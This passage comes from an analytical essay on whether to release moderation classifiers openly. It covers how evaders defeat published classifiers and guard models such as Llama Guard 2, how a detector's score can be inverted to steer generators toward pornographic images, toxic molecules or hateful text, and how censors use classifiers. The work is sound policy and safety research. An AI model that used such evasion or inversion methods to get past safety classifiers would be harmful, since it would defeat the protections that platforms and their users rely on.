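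Trager's argument is strong for people who would develop their own methods, but weaker for those who would only use a tool someone else had made. In one of Leibowicz and colleagues' scenarios, a researcher publishes a result and a student builds it into free software for fun. A bully could then easily use that software to defeat detectors, although Leibowicz and colleagues add that such people often don't bother because they already use a different program.

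The risk of evasion is a good reason not to release a classifier only if platforms run the published model or something close to it, evaders have the skill and motive to study it, and defenders cannot adapt as fast as evaders do.

### Whether platforms run the published model

OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, makes different decisions from gpt-oss-safeguard, so content that evades the public model may not evade the private one. But Nolan reports that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too.

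Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, measured how often texts altered to fool one toxicity classifier also fool another. They trained four small classifiers, slightly altered texts until these classifiers misjudged them, and gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2, a much larger guard model from Meta. At most 15% of the texts that Llama Guard 2 had judged correctly before the changes fooled it afterwards. When the team used Llama Guard 2's published weights to alter the texts, 80.5% of attempts succeeded.

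This large difference suggests that a platform gains real protection by running a different model from the public one. But the small classifiers had little in common with Llama Guard 2. A public classifier that a platform downloads and lightly retrains would be much more similar to the original, and the study didn't test that case.

The first premise therefore holds best for platforms that run a released classifier unchanged, which are mostly the small platforms that open release is meant to help. If the classifier takes a written policy as input, these platforms at least write their own, which an evader may not have seen.

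Small platforms are also less attractive targets. SpamBayes, an open-source email filter, learned from each user's own mail. In the mailing-list thread *spammers have found work around?*, one reply explained that a personal filter is hard to evade reliably, and that spammers earn more by learning to fool a large provider's single filter. Small platforms would lose some of this protection if thousands of them adopted the same public classifier, because a method that evaded it on one platform would work on all of them.

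Keeping the weights private doesn't help much if the classifier answers unlimited queries. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that someone could defeat a 99.9% accurate detector with about 1,000 variations of the same item, on average, assuming each variation has an independent chance of getting through. The remaining advantage of a private model is that its host can notice a thousand similar submissions and block the account, while nobody sees the attempts people make on their own copy.

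### What spammers did with public rules

Spam filters are a long-running example of defenders publishing their methods. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter from the Apache Software Foundation, scores each message against rules that anyone can read. Reading a rule takes far less skill than studying a neural network's weights, so spammers had an easier task than someone trying to evade a modern classifier.

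Wilton and Mason, in *Rules Project*, disagree about how much the openness mattered. Loren Wilton reported that a rule usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours of somebody posting it on the users' mailing list, and was almost useless within a week. Wilton found it strange that the same rules were on every computer that ran SpamAssassin, and anyone could download them, yet this seemed to do no harm. Perhaps the spammers who mattered read the list but didn't bother to read the files. These are a developer's impressions, but they suggest that drawing attention to a specific weakness can matter more than making the whole system available.

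Justin Mason, another SpamAssassin developer, described on jmason.ie (2005) a test of one rule against a large collection of mail. The rule matched a formatting detail found in 17.5% of the spam and none of the legitimate mail. It entered the public code in May 2004 and went out with a full release that September. The mail dated from January 2004 to May 2005, so any sharp drop in the spam the rule caught after publication should have been visible. Mason chose the rule as an example of one that lasted, so it shows that a published rule can keep working but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

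Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* explains that some spammers, especially phishing gangs, follow the project's rules closely, but many don't. One rule matched a phrase from a 1990s chain letter and was still catching spam years later. Most spammers also relied on software that other people wrote. To evade a new rule, the software's developer had to notice it, change the program and release a new version, and the spammers then had to upgrade. This could take months, and some spammers kept using old versions for years. So a skilled developer can pass an evasion method on to unskilled users, as Leibowicz and colleagues fear, but defenders may have some time before it spreads.

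AOL, one of the largest targets for spam, kept its filter secret, but spammers apparently worked out enough about it by trial and error to get past it. SpamAssassin's developers had noticed spammers altering their messages after a similar open-source filter, Razor, appeared, and the changes seemed meant to defeat Razor. The developers later saw the documentation for a piece of spam software, which showed that its makers were trying to get past AOL's filter.

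Larger studies show that spam changed quickly in some ways and slowly in others. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman ran 169,274 spam emails from a five-year period through SpamAssassin's tests and found that some techniques died out while others persisted alongside the filter. In *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, Wang, Irani and Pu examined 5.1 million emails from 1998 to 2013 and describe an arms race in which spam changed continually. Neither study separates the effect of publishing a filter from the effect of using one, since spammers have a reason to adapt to any filter that blocks their mail, published or not.

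Spammers sent mail in bulk for profit, so a small improvement in evading filters could earn enough to justify a lot of effort. Someone who posts a single angry insult has no such reason to study a classifier. Organised fraudsters and state propagandists seem much more likely to study a released classifier than people who engage in everyday harassment.

### Why secrecy suits a key better than a classifier

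Supporters of openness often appeal to a principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes the principle as a warning against using secrecy as the main protection. The paper accepts that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, as one measure among several.

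Kerckhoffs's principle allows a cipher one secret, its key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that when the principle is applied to machine learning, defenders should generally be able to replace such a secret easily if it leaks, and adversaries should not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system.

The owner of a cryptographic key can generate a new one almost instantly, and a good cipher doesn't reveal its key to people who use it. Replacing a trained classifier, by contrast, takes new training and perhaps new labelled data, and a replacement trained on the same data may well have many of the same gaps. Every answer a classifier gives also reveals something about how it judges content.

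A developer shouldn't rely on keeping a classifier secret, but publishing one isn't necessarily safe either. A published cipher still protects messages because the key stays secret. A classifier has no equivalent of a key, so once its weights are public, the operator can withhold only minor details such as the threshold or the policy.

Hall and colleagues also raise a problem for which they know of no good parallel in security. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A classifier's score is a proxy for how harmful a text is, and an evader tries to lower the score without making the text less harmful. Publishing such a metric can therefore make the system less useful.

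Research on machine learning suggests that secrecy gives classifiers modest protection. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) found that a classifier is easier to attack when it reveals too much about which features it relies on. The paper argues that hiding this information is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle as long as security doesn't depend on secrecy alone. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), however, concludes that concealment has limited benefits because motivated adversaries get around it.

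Legal scholar Peter Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares how much disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Publishing a military plan mostly helps attackers. Advocates of open-source software assume that publishing code gives attackers little help and improves defences. Publishing a classifier could help both sides considerably, so whether openness improves security depends on which effect is larger.

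Swire attributes the difference to repetition. Secrecy works well against a first attack but poorly when attackers can easily try again and learn each time, as they can with most software. In an exchange quoted in Aitel's *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), Swire added that attackers can't always repeat an attack, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system. By this reasoning, secrecy protects a hosted classifier with strict query limits more than one that anyone can query freely, so publishing the hosted one gives up more protection.

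According to Swire, disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many users, its developer can't reach the friendly ones without also reaching hostile ones, and nobody can order users to install a fix. This describes a classifier used by thousands of small forums fairly well, but not one used only by a short list of known organisations.

Park and Park (2026) go further in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* and prove that, under certain assumptions, closed systems can be more dangerous. In their model, well-meaning and malicious hackers of equal skill choose which systems to examine. Examining an open system is free, examining a closed one has a cost, and malicious hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw. If examining a closed system costs $5,000, and the expected reward is $2,000 for an honest researcher and $20,000 for a criminal, only the criminal will examine it.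 With enough hackers, every closed system in the model is more likely than any open one to have its flaws found first by someone malicious.

This resembles what happened to AOL's filter. But in the model, it counts as a success when an honest researcher finds a flaw first, because the researcher will report it and the developer can then fix it. Park and Park leave out what happens after the discovery. A few lines of code may fix a software flaw, but a classifier has no such lines to correct, and a developer who closes one gap may leave many similar ones open.

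### Whether repair keeps up

Mavroudis's long-term optimism depends on defenders being able to fix the weaknesses that outsiders find. Furniturewala and Zubiaga provide some evidence that access to a model's weights helps with this. Their classifiers contain components called attention heads, which pass information between the words of a text. The team switched these off one at a time to see which ones let altered texts fool the classifier. One classifier, trained on comments from a Jigsaw dataset, had 0.21% accuracy on the altered comments that had fooled it. Switching off one of its 144 heads raised that accuracy by 70.4 percentage points. The fix needed no retraining and worked equally well on examples that the team had set aside. With two heads off, accuracy on ordinary comments fell by only 0.6 points.

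The result is weaker evidence about evasion than it first appears. The team started with 583 toxic and 6,817 harmless comments, and 2,415 of the altered versions fooled the classifier. At least three-quarters of those must have been harmless comments that it wrongly flagged as toxic. The classifier also relied heavily on the head that the team switched off to recognise toxic text. With two heads off, accuracy on unaltered comments fell by 1.67 points when 10% of them were toxic, and by 36.88 points when 90% were. These figures imply that recall fell by about 41 points, so a moderator who used the repaired classifier would miss far more ordinary abuse.

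The team's tests on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, are more relevant to evasion. For one classifier, about 45% of the altered texts were toxic. Switching off one head restored only 23.5 points of accuracy on the altered texts, but retraining on altered examples raised accuracy from zero to 58.9% without reducing it on ordinary text. In Llama Guard 2, switching off one of 1,024 heads restored 37.3 points, though the team didn't measure how this affected accuracy on ordinary text.

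None of these tests included an evader who studied the repaired model and tried again. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against such an attacker the most important part of any evaluation, and think tests against attackers who ignore the defence have very limited value. If a developer also publishes the repaired weights, evaders can start again with the new version.

Developers can also make repairs like these without publishing the weights. Open release lets outsiders contribute, as Furniturewala and Zubiaga did with their work on Llama Guard 2. Hall and colleagues cite a warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix problems promptly. A developer could get some of the same help by giving the weights to selected researchers.

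Releasing a classifier can also deprive its developer of information about how people try to evade it. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asks whether a system could become more secure by learning from the attackers who probe it. A developer could improve a hosted classifier this way, because they see the queries. When evaders practise on a downloaded copy, the developer may see only the finished result, or nothing.

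Mason favored keeping SpamAssassin's rules public and updating them very quickly, using a script that delivered new rules to users. He made an exception for information that had to stay secret to convict a major spammer. A policy-following classifier can also be updated quickly when the gap is in the policy, since a moderator can add a missing slang term in minutes. When the model misreads the text itself, rewriting the policy may not help, and the developer has to retrain the model. The retrained model then protects only the platforms that install it.

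## Whether a detector can be used to produce or find what it detects

Evaders try to lower a classifier's score, but people looking for high-scoring content can use the same score to find it. A collector can run the same program as a moderator and keep everything above a threshold instead of deleting it. The collector can search existing material or sort the output of a generator (a model that produces text, images or other content). Using the score to steer a generator towards the content the classifier was built to detect is called inversion.

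### What selection does to the odds

As a harmless example, suppose that 100 of a shop's 10,000 product reviews are rude, and someone runs all 10,000 through a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The classifier selects 90 of the rude reviews and 495 of the 9,900 polite ones, so about 15% of its selection is rude. A moderator would consider that precision poor, but it is a big improvement for someone looking for rude reviews, who now has to read an average of six or seven to find one instead of 100.

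The gain is easier to follow in odds. Before selection, the odds that a review is rude are 1 to 99. With recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

odds after selection = odds before selection × *r*/*f*

Here *r*/*f* is 18, and the odds become 18 to 99. A better detector has a larger multiplier:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Odds multiplied by | Rude reviews selected | Polite reviews selected | Rude share of selection |
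|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A detector can be too weak for moderation and still be good for searching. The third row could be the first row's classifier with a much stricter threshold. It misses 70% of the rude reviews, which would make it useless to most moderators but not to a collector who needs only a few examples.

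The same arithmetic applies when a program writes the reviews. If it writes 10,000 and 1% are rude, the classifier can again pick out 585 candidates. Sorting requires only scores, so a hosted classifier is enough if its host allows the queries. Finding each rude review takes about 111 queries, so a strict query limit would be a significant obstacle.

Researchers routinely search archives this way. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts hate speech at about 1% of online speech and notes that earlier teams used classifiers to find examples worth labelling. Markov and colleagues did this for OpenAI's text classifier and measured the gain. Hateful text made up 0.17% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic and 3.09% of the texts they chose using the classifier, an 18-fold increase. Across their eight categories, the increase ranged from 10-fold to 22-fold. Selecting only high-scoring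 texts would probably have found a higher proportion of harmful text, because the team also included random and borderline texts. A government could use a classifier to search for political speech in the same way.

### Yahoo's pornography detector

In September 2016 Yahoo published open_nsfw, a neural network that scores how unsuitable images are for the workplace. According to The Register's *Yahoo! couldn't! detect! hackers! in! its! network! but! can! spot! NSFW! smut!*, the company wanted other developers to experiment with the model and suggest improvements. Yahoo withheld the training images "due to the nature of the data". The Register remarked that the software would be great for finding such material.

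Within weeks, Gabriel Goh had used the model to make images. *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* describes how he connected the classifier to a generator, trained on unrelated photographs, that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The generator's random pictures looked like abstract art, and the classifier gave them low scores. Goh then adjusted the numbers step by step to raise the score. The results were still abstract, but Goh considered them clearly pornographic.

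This method depends on the published weights, because Goh used them to calculate which small change would raise the score. Someone with access only to scores would have to find such changes by trial and error.

Goh also looked for pictures with the lowest possible score. They showed hills, streams and pleasant countryside, probably because the harmless images in Yahoo's training set included a lot of scenery. Yahoo had kept the training images private, but anyone with the weights could still learn something about them.

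The case shows that people can quickly invert a published classifier, but it is weak evidence of harm. Pornography was already easy to find in 2016, and abstract pictures were no substitute for it. The generator was the limiting factor, because the classifier could steer it towards images with higher scores but couldn't make those images realistic.

### A drug-design program in reverse

In a better-known case, the score measured toxicity. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, designs drugs with a program called MegaSyn, which proposes molecules and scores them with predictive models. Predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues changed the scoring so that toxicity raised it instead.

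Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the program generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons. The team published a commentary on the experiment in 2022. They did not make or test any of the molecules, and they chose not to narrow the list further by computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had demonstrated a possible threat.

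Urbina and colleagues proposed several controls. People requesting easily misused models, data or code would join a waiting list while their credentials were checked. Developers could also offer drug-design tools through a hosted service that limits who may use it, how many molecules they can generate and how toxic those molecules may be. A service that returned only molecules with low predicted toxicity would be hard to use to find toxic ones. If it returned toxicity scores for any molecule submitted, users could still pick out the most toxic, so limiting the number of molecules matters too.

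Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thought such regulation could be premature. She told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not* points out that the predictions may be wrong. But Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University argued that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up weapon development.

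Much of this disagreement is about how useful a high score is. Anyone can read a review and see whether it is rude, so a false positive wastes only a few seconds, but a wrong prediction about a molecule is much harder to discover. The known weapons on the list suggest that the score has some validity, but they don't establish what share of the other predictions is correct. Without that number, nobody can say how much closer the list would bring someone to a weapon.

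The experiment is also weaker evidence about open release than its fame suggests, because the company reversed its own program and so already had everything a release would have given an outsider. The rest required only public data and a 2015 Mac. An outsider with the skill to build a comparable program would gain less from a published toxicity model than one who could only run finished software.

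### Steering text towards a score

Between about 2019 and 2021, researchers developed several ways of steering a language model with a classifier, mostly to make its output less toxic. Language models at the time continued whatever text they received but didn't reliably follow instructions, so asking for a friendly answer didn't help much.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, presented a method known as PPLM. It attaches a small classifier to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Before GPT-2 picks each word, the classifier reads the model's internal activations (the numbers that represent the text so far) and estimates how likely the text is to have some attribute, such as positive sentiment. The program calculates how to change the activations so as to raise that estimate, and makes a few small changes. GPT-2 then chooses the next word from the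 altered activations, and the process starts again. If *x* is a text and *a* the attribute, the aim is to sample from

*p*(*x* | *a*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × *p*(*a* | *x*)

where the language model supplies *p*(*x*), how plausible the text is, and the classifier supplies *p*(*a* | *x*), how likely it is to have the attribute.

The team compared this with generating several texts and keeping the one that scored best. People judged how often the results had the intended sentiment or topic. For topics, the team used lists of typical words instead of a trained classifier.

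| Method | Intended sentiment | Intended topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 19.3% | 11.1% |
| Keeping the best of several texts | 41.5% | 15.8% |
| Steering | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| Steering, then keeping the best | 73.7% | 51.7% |

Choosing among finished texts roughly tripled the odds of getting the target sentiment, and combining it with steering multiplied the original odds by about 12. For topics, choosing helped much less, since GPT-2 rarely wrote on the right topic without steering. Steering did better because it changes what the model writes and so doesn't depend on a lucky sample.

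Dathathri and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to make a language model's output less toxic, by shifting the model's activations in the direction that lowered the classifier's toxicity score. On prompts that other researchers had designed to provoke racist text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that nearly the same mechanism could make text more toxic, but judge that their work creates more value than risk overall.

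PPLM was slow, and *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that was more than 30 times faster. A small language model estimates how likely each possible next word would be in, say, a positive review and in a negative one, and the comparison shows which words to favour. Words common in both kinds of review cancel out, so a model trained on film reviews could give passages of fiction a positive or negative tone without turning them into film reviews.

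Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, reduced the choice of direction to a plus or minus sign. Their method combines three language models:

*P*(next word) = softmax(*z* + *α*(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻))

Here *z* is the main model's raw scores for every possible next word, *z*⁺ comes from a model trained on one kind of text, and *z*⁻ comes from a model trained on the opposite kind. Softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities, and *α* sets how strongly the two smaller models affect the scores. When *z*⁺ came from a model trained on positive reviews and *z*⁻ from one trained on negative reviews, an *α* of 3.2 made about 94% of continuations of neutral openings positive. About 4% were positive with an *α* of −3.2, compared with about 50% for the main model alone.

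For toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained one model on harmless comments and another on toxic ones. Using the pair to steer a language model lowered the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts from 52% to about 13%. They warn that people could also use the technique to generate hateful text automatically. About 650 toxic comments were enough training data to match GeDi, so withholding a toxicity classifier would have done little to stop anyone determined to steer a model toward toxic text.

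People who want text in a particular style now mostly ask a model for it. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) compared steering methods with plain requests to instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to do what users ask. Human raters scored the results from 1 to 10. With Mistral Instruct, a plain request for positive text averaged 8.11, and the better of two steering methods averaged 7.53. The scores for avoiding toxicity were 7.86 and 7.48, a difference smaller than the stated margin of error. One of the researchers did the same tasks by hand and scored about as well as the plain requests. Steering still appears in research, and *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) uses GeDi and DExperts as points of comparison. But unlike a plain request, both methods need extra models that somebody has to train.

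### When inversion adds real danger

In the odds formula, a generator that never produces the harmful content has odds of zero before selection, and multiplying them by 18 leaves them at zero. Steering can produce content that selection wouldn't find, but as Goh's pictures show, it can't supply skills that the generator lacks. Inversion is therefore dangerous only with a capable generator, and a search can find harmful material only if the archive contains it.

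The classifier must also provide information that the generator and its user don't already have. Suppose a model writes a rude review nine times out of ten when asked for one. Selecting outputs with the same classifier would raise that share from 90% to 99.4%, which hardly seems worth the effort. The gain is large when the generator could produce the content but its user can't ask for it effectively or recognise it in the output, which is much more true of toxic molecules than of rude reviews.

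Finally, the score has to stay accurate on content unlike the training data. The multiplier of 18 depends on the false-positive rate staying at 5% on the generator's output. If the rate were 45% and recall stayed the same, the multiplier would be 2, and only about 2% of the selected reviews would be rude. Steering makes this problem worse because it pushes the generator towards anything that scores high, including the classifier's mistakes. Dathathri and colleagues found that unchecked steering soon led to unrealistic text that merely fooled the classifier, so they had to keep pulling GPT-2 back towards its normal way of writing.

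Classifiers vary a lot in how well their scores work on material unlike their training data. The sentiment classifier in PPLM was trained on film reviews and still worked on texts about potatoes and paintings. Ashok and Póczos warn, however, that classifiers used for steering are almost always applied to text from a different source than their training data. Goh's countryside pictures suggest how odd the results can be, since the classifier had apparently learned to treat rolling hills as a sign of safety.

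All three conditions must hold at once, which is most likely when a classifier contains expert knowledge, as some guard models for weapons-related requests might.

### Hate speech

Models capable of generating hate speech have existed for years. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about minority groups, about half of them meant to be hateful, as training material for better detectors. The team produced 260,012 of these, or 95%, by prompting GPT-3 without a classifier to guide it. In a sample of 792 statements, 90.5% looked human-written to most annotators.

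Prompting did not always work. When the team checked a small set of statements generated from hateful prompts, annotators judged about two-thirds toxic. A classifier could have filtered out the failures, but so could a person reading them. Zheng and colleagues found this even easier a year later. When existing datasets had too few examples for some of Facebook's hate speech rules, they filled some of the gaps by asking a version of GPT-3 for hateful sentences.

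The information in the classifier is also not unique to it. Language models were trained on enough hate speech to recognise it, and they labelled the training data for several of the classifiers discussed earlier. One of these was LionGuard, so even its information about Singlish was available elsewhere.

The danger of inversion is a poor reason to withhold a hate speech classifier, even though today's chatbots often refuse to write hate speech and may be harder to prompt than GPT-3 was. Sorting a model's outputs doesn't help if they are all refusals. Steering might get past a refusal, but it requires access to the model's activations or word probabilities, which usually means having its weights. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, and doesn't need the classifier to do so.

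### When the classifier can write

A policy-following classifier built on a language model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, may also be a generator, because people can ask it to write content as well as judge it. A fixed-category classifier like open_nsfw needs a separate generator to produce anything.

OpenAI doesn't recommend using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but tested it as one because anyone who downloads the weights can use it that way. The tests measured how often the models avoided unsafe answers when users asked for forbidden content. On OpenAI's older set of requests, which is now too easy to be very informative, the safeguard models generally scored within one to three percentage points of the gpt-oss models they came from.

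A newer test set, with long conversations that resemble real use, showed larger differences. Each safeguard model did worse than the gpt-oss model of the same size in nine of eleven categories, though both did better on illicit sexual content. For threatening hate speech, the rate of unsafe answers was about 10% for the larger gpt-oss model and 17% for its safeguard version. For requests about violent wrongdoing, it was about 26% for the smaller gpt-oss model and 34% for its safeguard version. OpenAI calls the declines "minor", which is fair for some categories but understates these two.

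Refusal scores only describe how a model behaves as published. For open weights, what somebody could get from the model after retraining matters more. To assess this, OpenAI relied on an earlier study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In it, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other models to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could achieve.

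The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the "High" capability level in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* adds that the larger gpt-oss model, without such retraining, also didn't reach the company's indicative thresholds for that level. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models, but would not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

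OpenAI then applied the same conclusion to gpt-oss-safeguard, because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training the classifier. The argument is sensible as far as knowledge is concerned, because training a model to apply moderation policies is unlikely to teach it much biology that it didn't already know. Since gpt-oss was already public, someone looking for a model to retrain for harmful purposes also gained little from a second version.

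The argument doesn't cover inversion, because the training did make the models better at classifying content. OpenAI's technical report contains no test in which the classifier's verdicts guide another generator, but the published accuracy figures give some idea of how much the training could help with this. On public datasets the safeguard models did only slightly better than gpt-oss, so anyone who wanted an open model to sort a generator's output already had one nearly as good. The safeguard models had a larger advantage in applying several policies at once, which would matter most to someone with a complicated description of what they were looking for.

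## Using classifiers to censor and watch people

A censor can use a released classifier exactly as its developer published it, whereas evasion depends on the classifier's mistakes and inversion needs a capable generator. If someone released a classifier that finds announcements of street protests, a newspaper could use it to decide where to send reporters, and a police force could use it to decide whom to arrest. Whoever runs the classifier chooses what to look for and what happens to the people it flags.

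Researchers who build classifiers often don't say what should happen to people whose content is flagged. *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) examined how 49 highly cited papers on hate speech and related tasks present their purpose. The most common framing, about 45% of those recorded, was a system that detects toxic content, without specifying who would act on it or how.

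### Telling moderation from censorship

A forum that deletes insults and a state that deletes criticism both remove speech under a rule. Four things help to tell them apart: who sets the rule, whether it is public, whether people can appeal and whether they can leave. The state in the table below is China, and its description comes from *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank.

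| | Forum that bans insults | Employer that scans staff messages | State that searches for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | The people who run the forum, perhaps with its members | The employer | The ruling party, which leaves companies to enforce it |
| Is it public | Usually, as posted rules | Sometimes, in a staff handbook | Only in broad terms, such as a ban on harming "the national image" |
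| Can people appeal | Usually, to a moderator | Perhaps, to the organisation that flagged them | Not through any formal process |
| Can people leave | Easily | By giving up their job | By leaving the country |

The employer could resemble either the forum or the state. A published rule against sending customer records outside the company, with a hearing before any punishment, resembles the forum's rule. A secret search for staff who discuss forming a union is much closer to what the state does, even if the employer uses the same software for both.

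A privately owned platform can also enforce a state's rules. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that when a user of WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about the conversation, the message appeared on the sender's desktop but disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, treats this as state censorship, which it is by the four tests. Tencent's moderation system can also scan nicknames, group messages and internal announcements on workplace platforms for prohibited content, so an employer that uses it may be enforcing the state's rules along with its own.

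No single test is enough. Democracies also ban some content by law, such as threats, and residents can't easily leave the country to avoid the ban. But they can read the law, challenge a decision in court and campaign to change it. A ban on criticising the government would still be censorship even if the government published it and allowed appeals, because people need to criticise a government to get its rules changed.

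### Why a written rule costs less than a new model

A fixed-category classifier is useful to a censor if one of its categories covers what the censor wants to find. A state that bans pornography could use Yahoo's open_nsfw unchanged, but a state that wants to find invitations to a vigil would have to retrain a hate speech classifier first.

Training a classifier for censorship takes little computing power. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) turned a general-purpose language model with 4 billion parameters into a hate speech detector in about a day on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. It averaged 70.3 across 17 tests, against 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. But they trained it on about 650,000 examples from 36 existing datasets, and a censor can't count on having similar data for dissent. Law describes an "authoritarian data problem": people who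 fear punishment keep quiet or write in code, so the state has fewer examples to train on. Posts from foreign platforms only partly fill the gap, because people there write about politics differently.

With a policy-following classifier, a censor could instead write a few hundred words defining a call to protest, and edit them when a new issue comes up. Supporters of open release praise this same feature. ROOST recommends gpt-oss-safeguard because organisations can "self-determine" their policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that models like CoPE turn moderation into "a policy writing problem", and that far more people can write policies than train models. Both points apply equally to a censorship office, and Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that CoPE could make repressive systems more effective.

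It would be hard to keep this feature for moderators and remove it for censors. CoPE's training on contradictory policies didn't depend on whether a policy was wise. A developer could train a model to refuse policies about political speech, but the model might also refuse to help a newspaper sort its archive. Anyone with the weights could also try to remove the refusal with more training.

A written rule doesn't solve the whole data problem, because it can list only the coded phrases that the censor already knows. Chinese protesters against COVID-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which no list of forbidden phrases would have covered. Chinese companies still hire people for such cases. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen".

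### What the documented cases used

In March 2025, China Media Project (2025) analysed part of a dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found on an unsecured server linked to the Chinese company Baidu. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the dataset takes up 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 pieces of content and prompts. Each article came with the same instruction for a language model to assign it to one of 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". The highest priorities were military matters, social developments and current affairs.

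When China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's Ernie Bot, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software could read. This didn't require a specialised moderation classifier. The labels could help train one, but China Media Project couldn't confirm who built the dataset or exactly what it was for. Because the categories are topics, including sport and culture, the dataset is better evidence of automated monitoring than of automated deletion.

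OpenAI has reported several related cases after banning the accounts involved. In one, *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), users who were probably in China wrote sales pitches for a tool that would search X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to attend protests about human rights in China. The pitches said the findings would go to Chinese authorities. Another account in the group asked ChatGPT to debug code that seemed to belong to the tool. The model most often listed in the code for the analysis was Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed the tool.

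In the later cases, users asked for plans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one who asked for project plans for a "probe" that would scan social media for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people it classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk. That system would search records, so it might not need a text classifier. In OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), users asked for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words, including general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI doesn't say which classifier, if any, these three systems would have used.

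So the known details point to general language models, and in the Peer Review case to an open one. This is only weak evidence that censors have no use for open moderation classifiers, because OpenAI sees only what people send to its service. It learned about the Llama model because somebody asked ChatGPT for help with the code. It would have no such record of an agency that downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard and had programmers who didn't need ChatGPT's help.

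### Whether censors need an open classifier

The usual reply to worries about repression is that states can build their own tools, and some have. Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, openly uses machine learning to find unwanted content. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* reports that the contractor Geedge Networks built provincial censorship systems separate from China's national one. When commercial models handled Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, the Chinese state funded laboratories to develop better ones for monitoring speech in those languages. An English-language classifier like CoPE would change little for a government with this much money and determination.

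The reply is weaker for organisations that can't afford a laboratory, such as a city police force, a mid-sized employer or the government of a small country. China's market shows that price matters to them. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, and Ryan and colleagues conclude that this has made it cheaper and easier to comply with the rules. Minor platforms now use AI tools that only the largest companies once had. Demand could also grow in other countries. In 2023 Freedom House, which Chakrabarti and colleagues cite, counted at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech.

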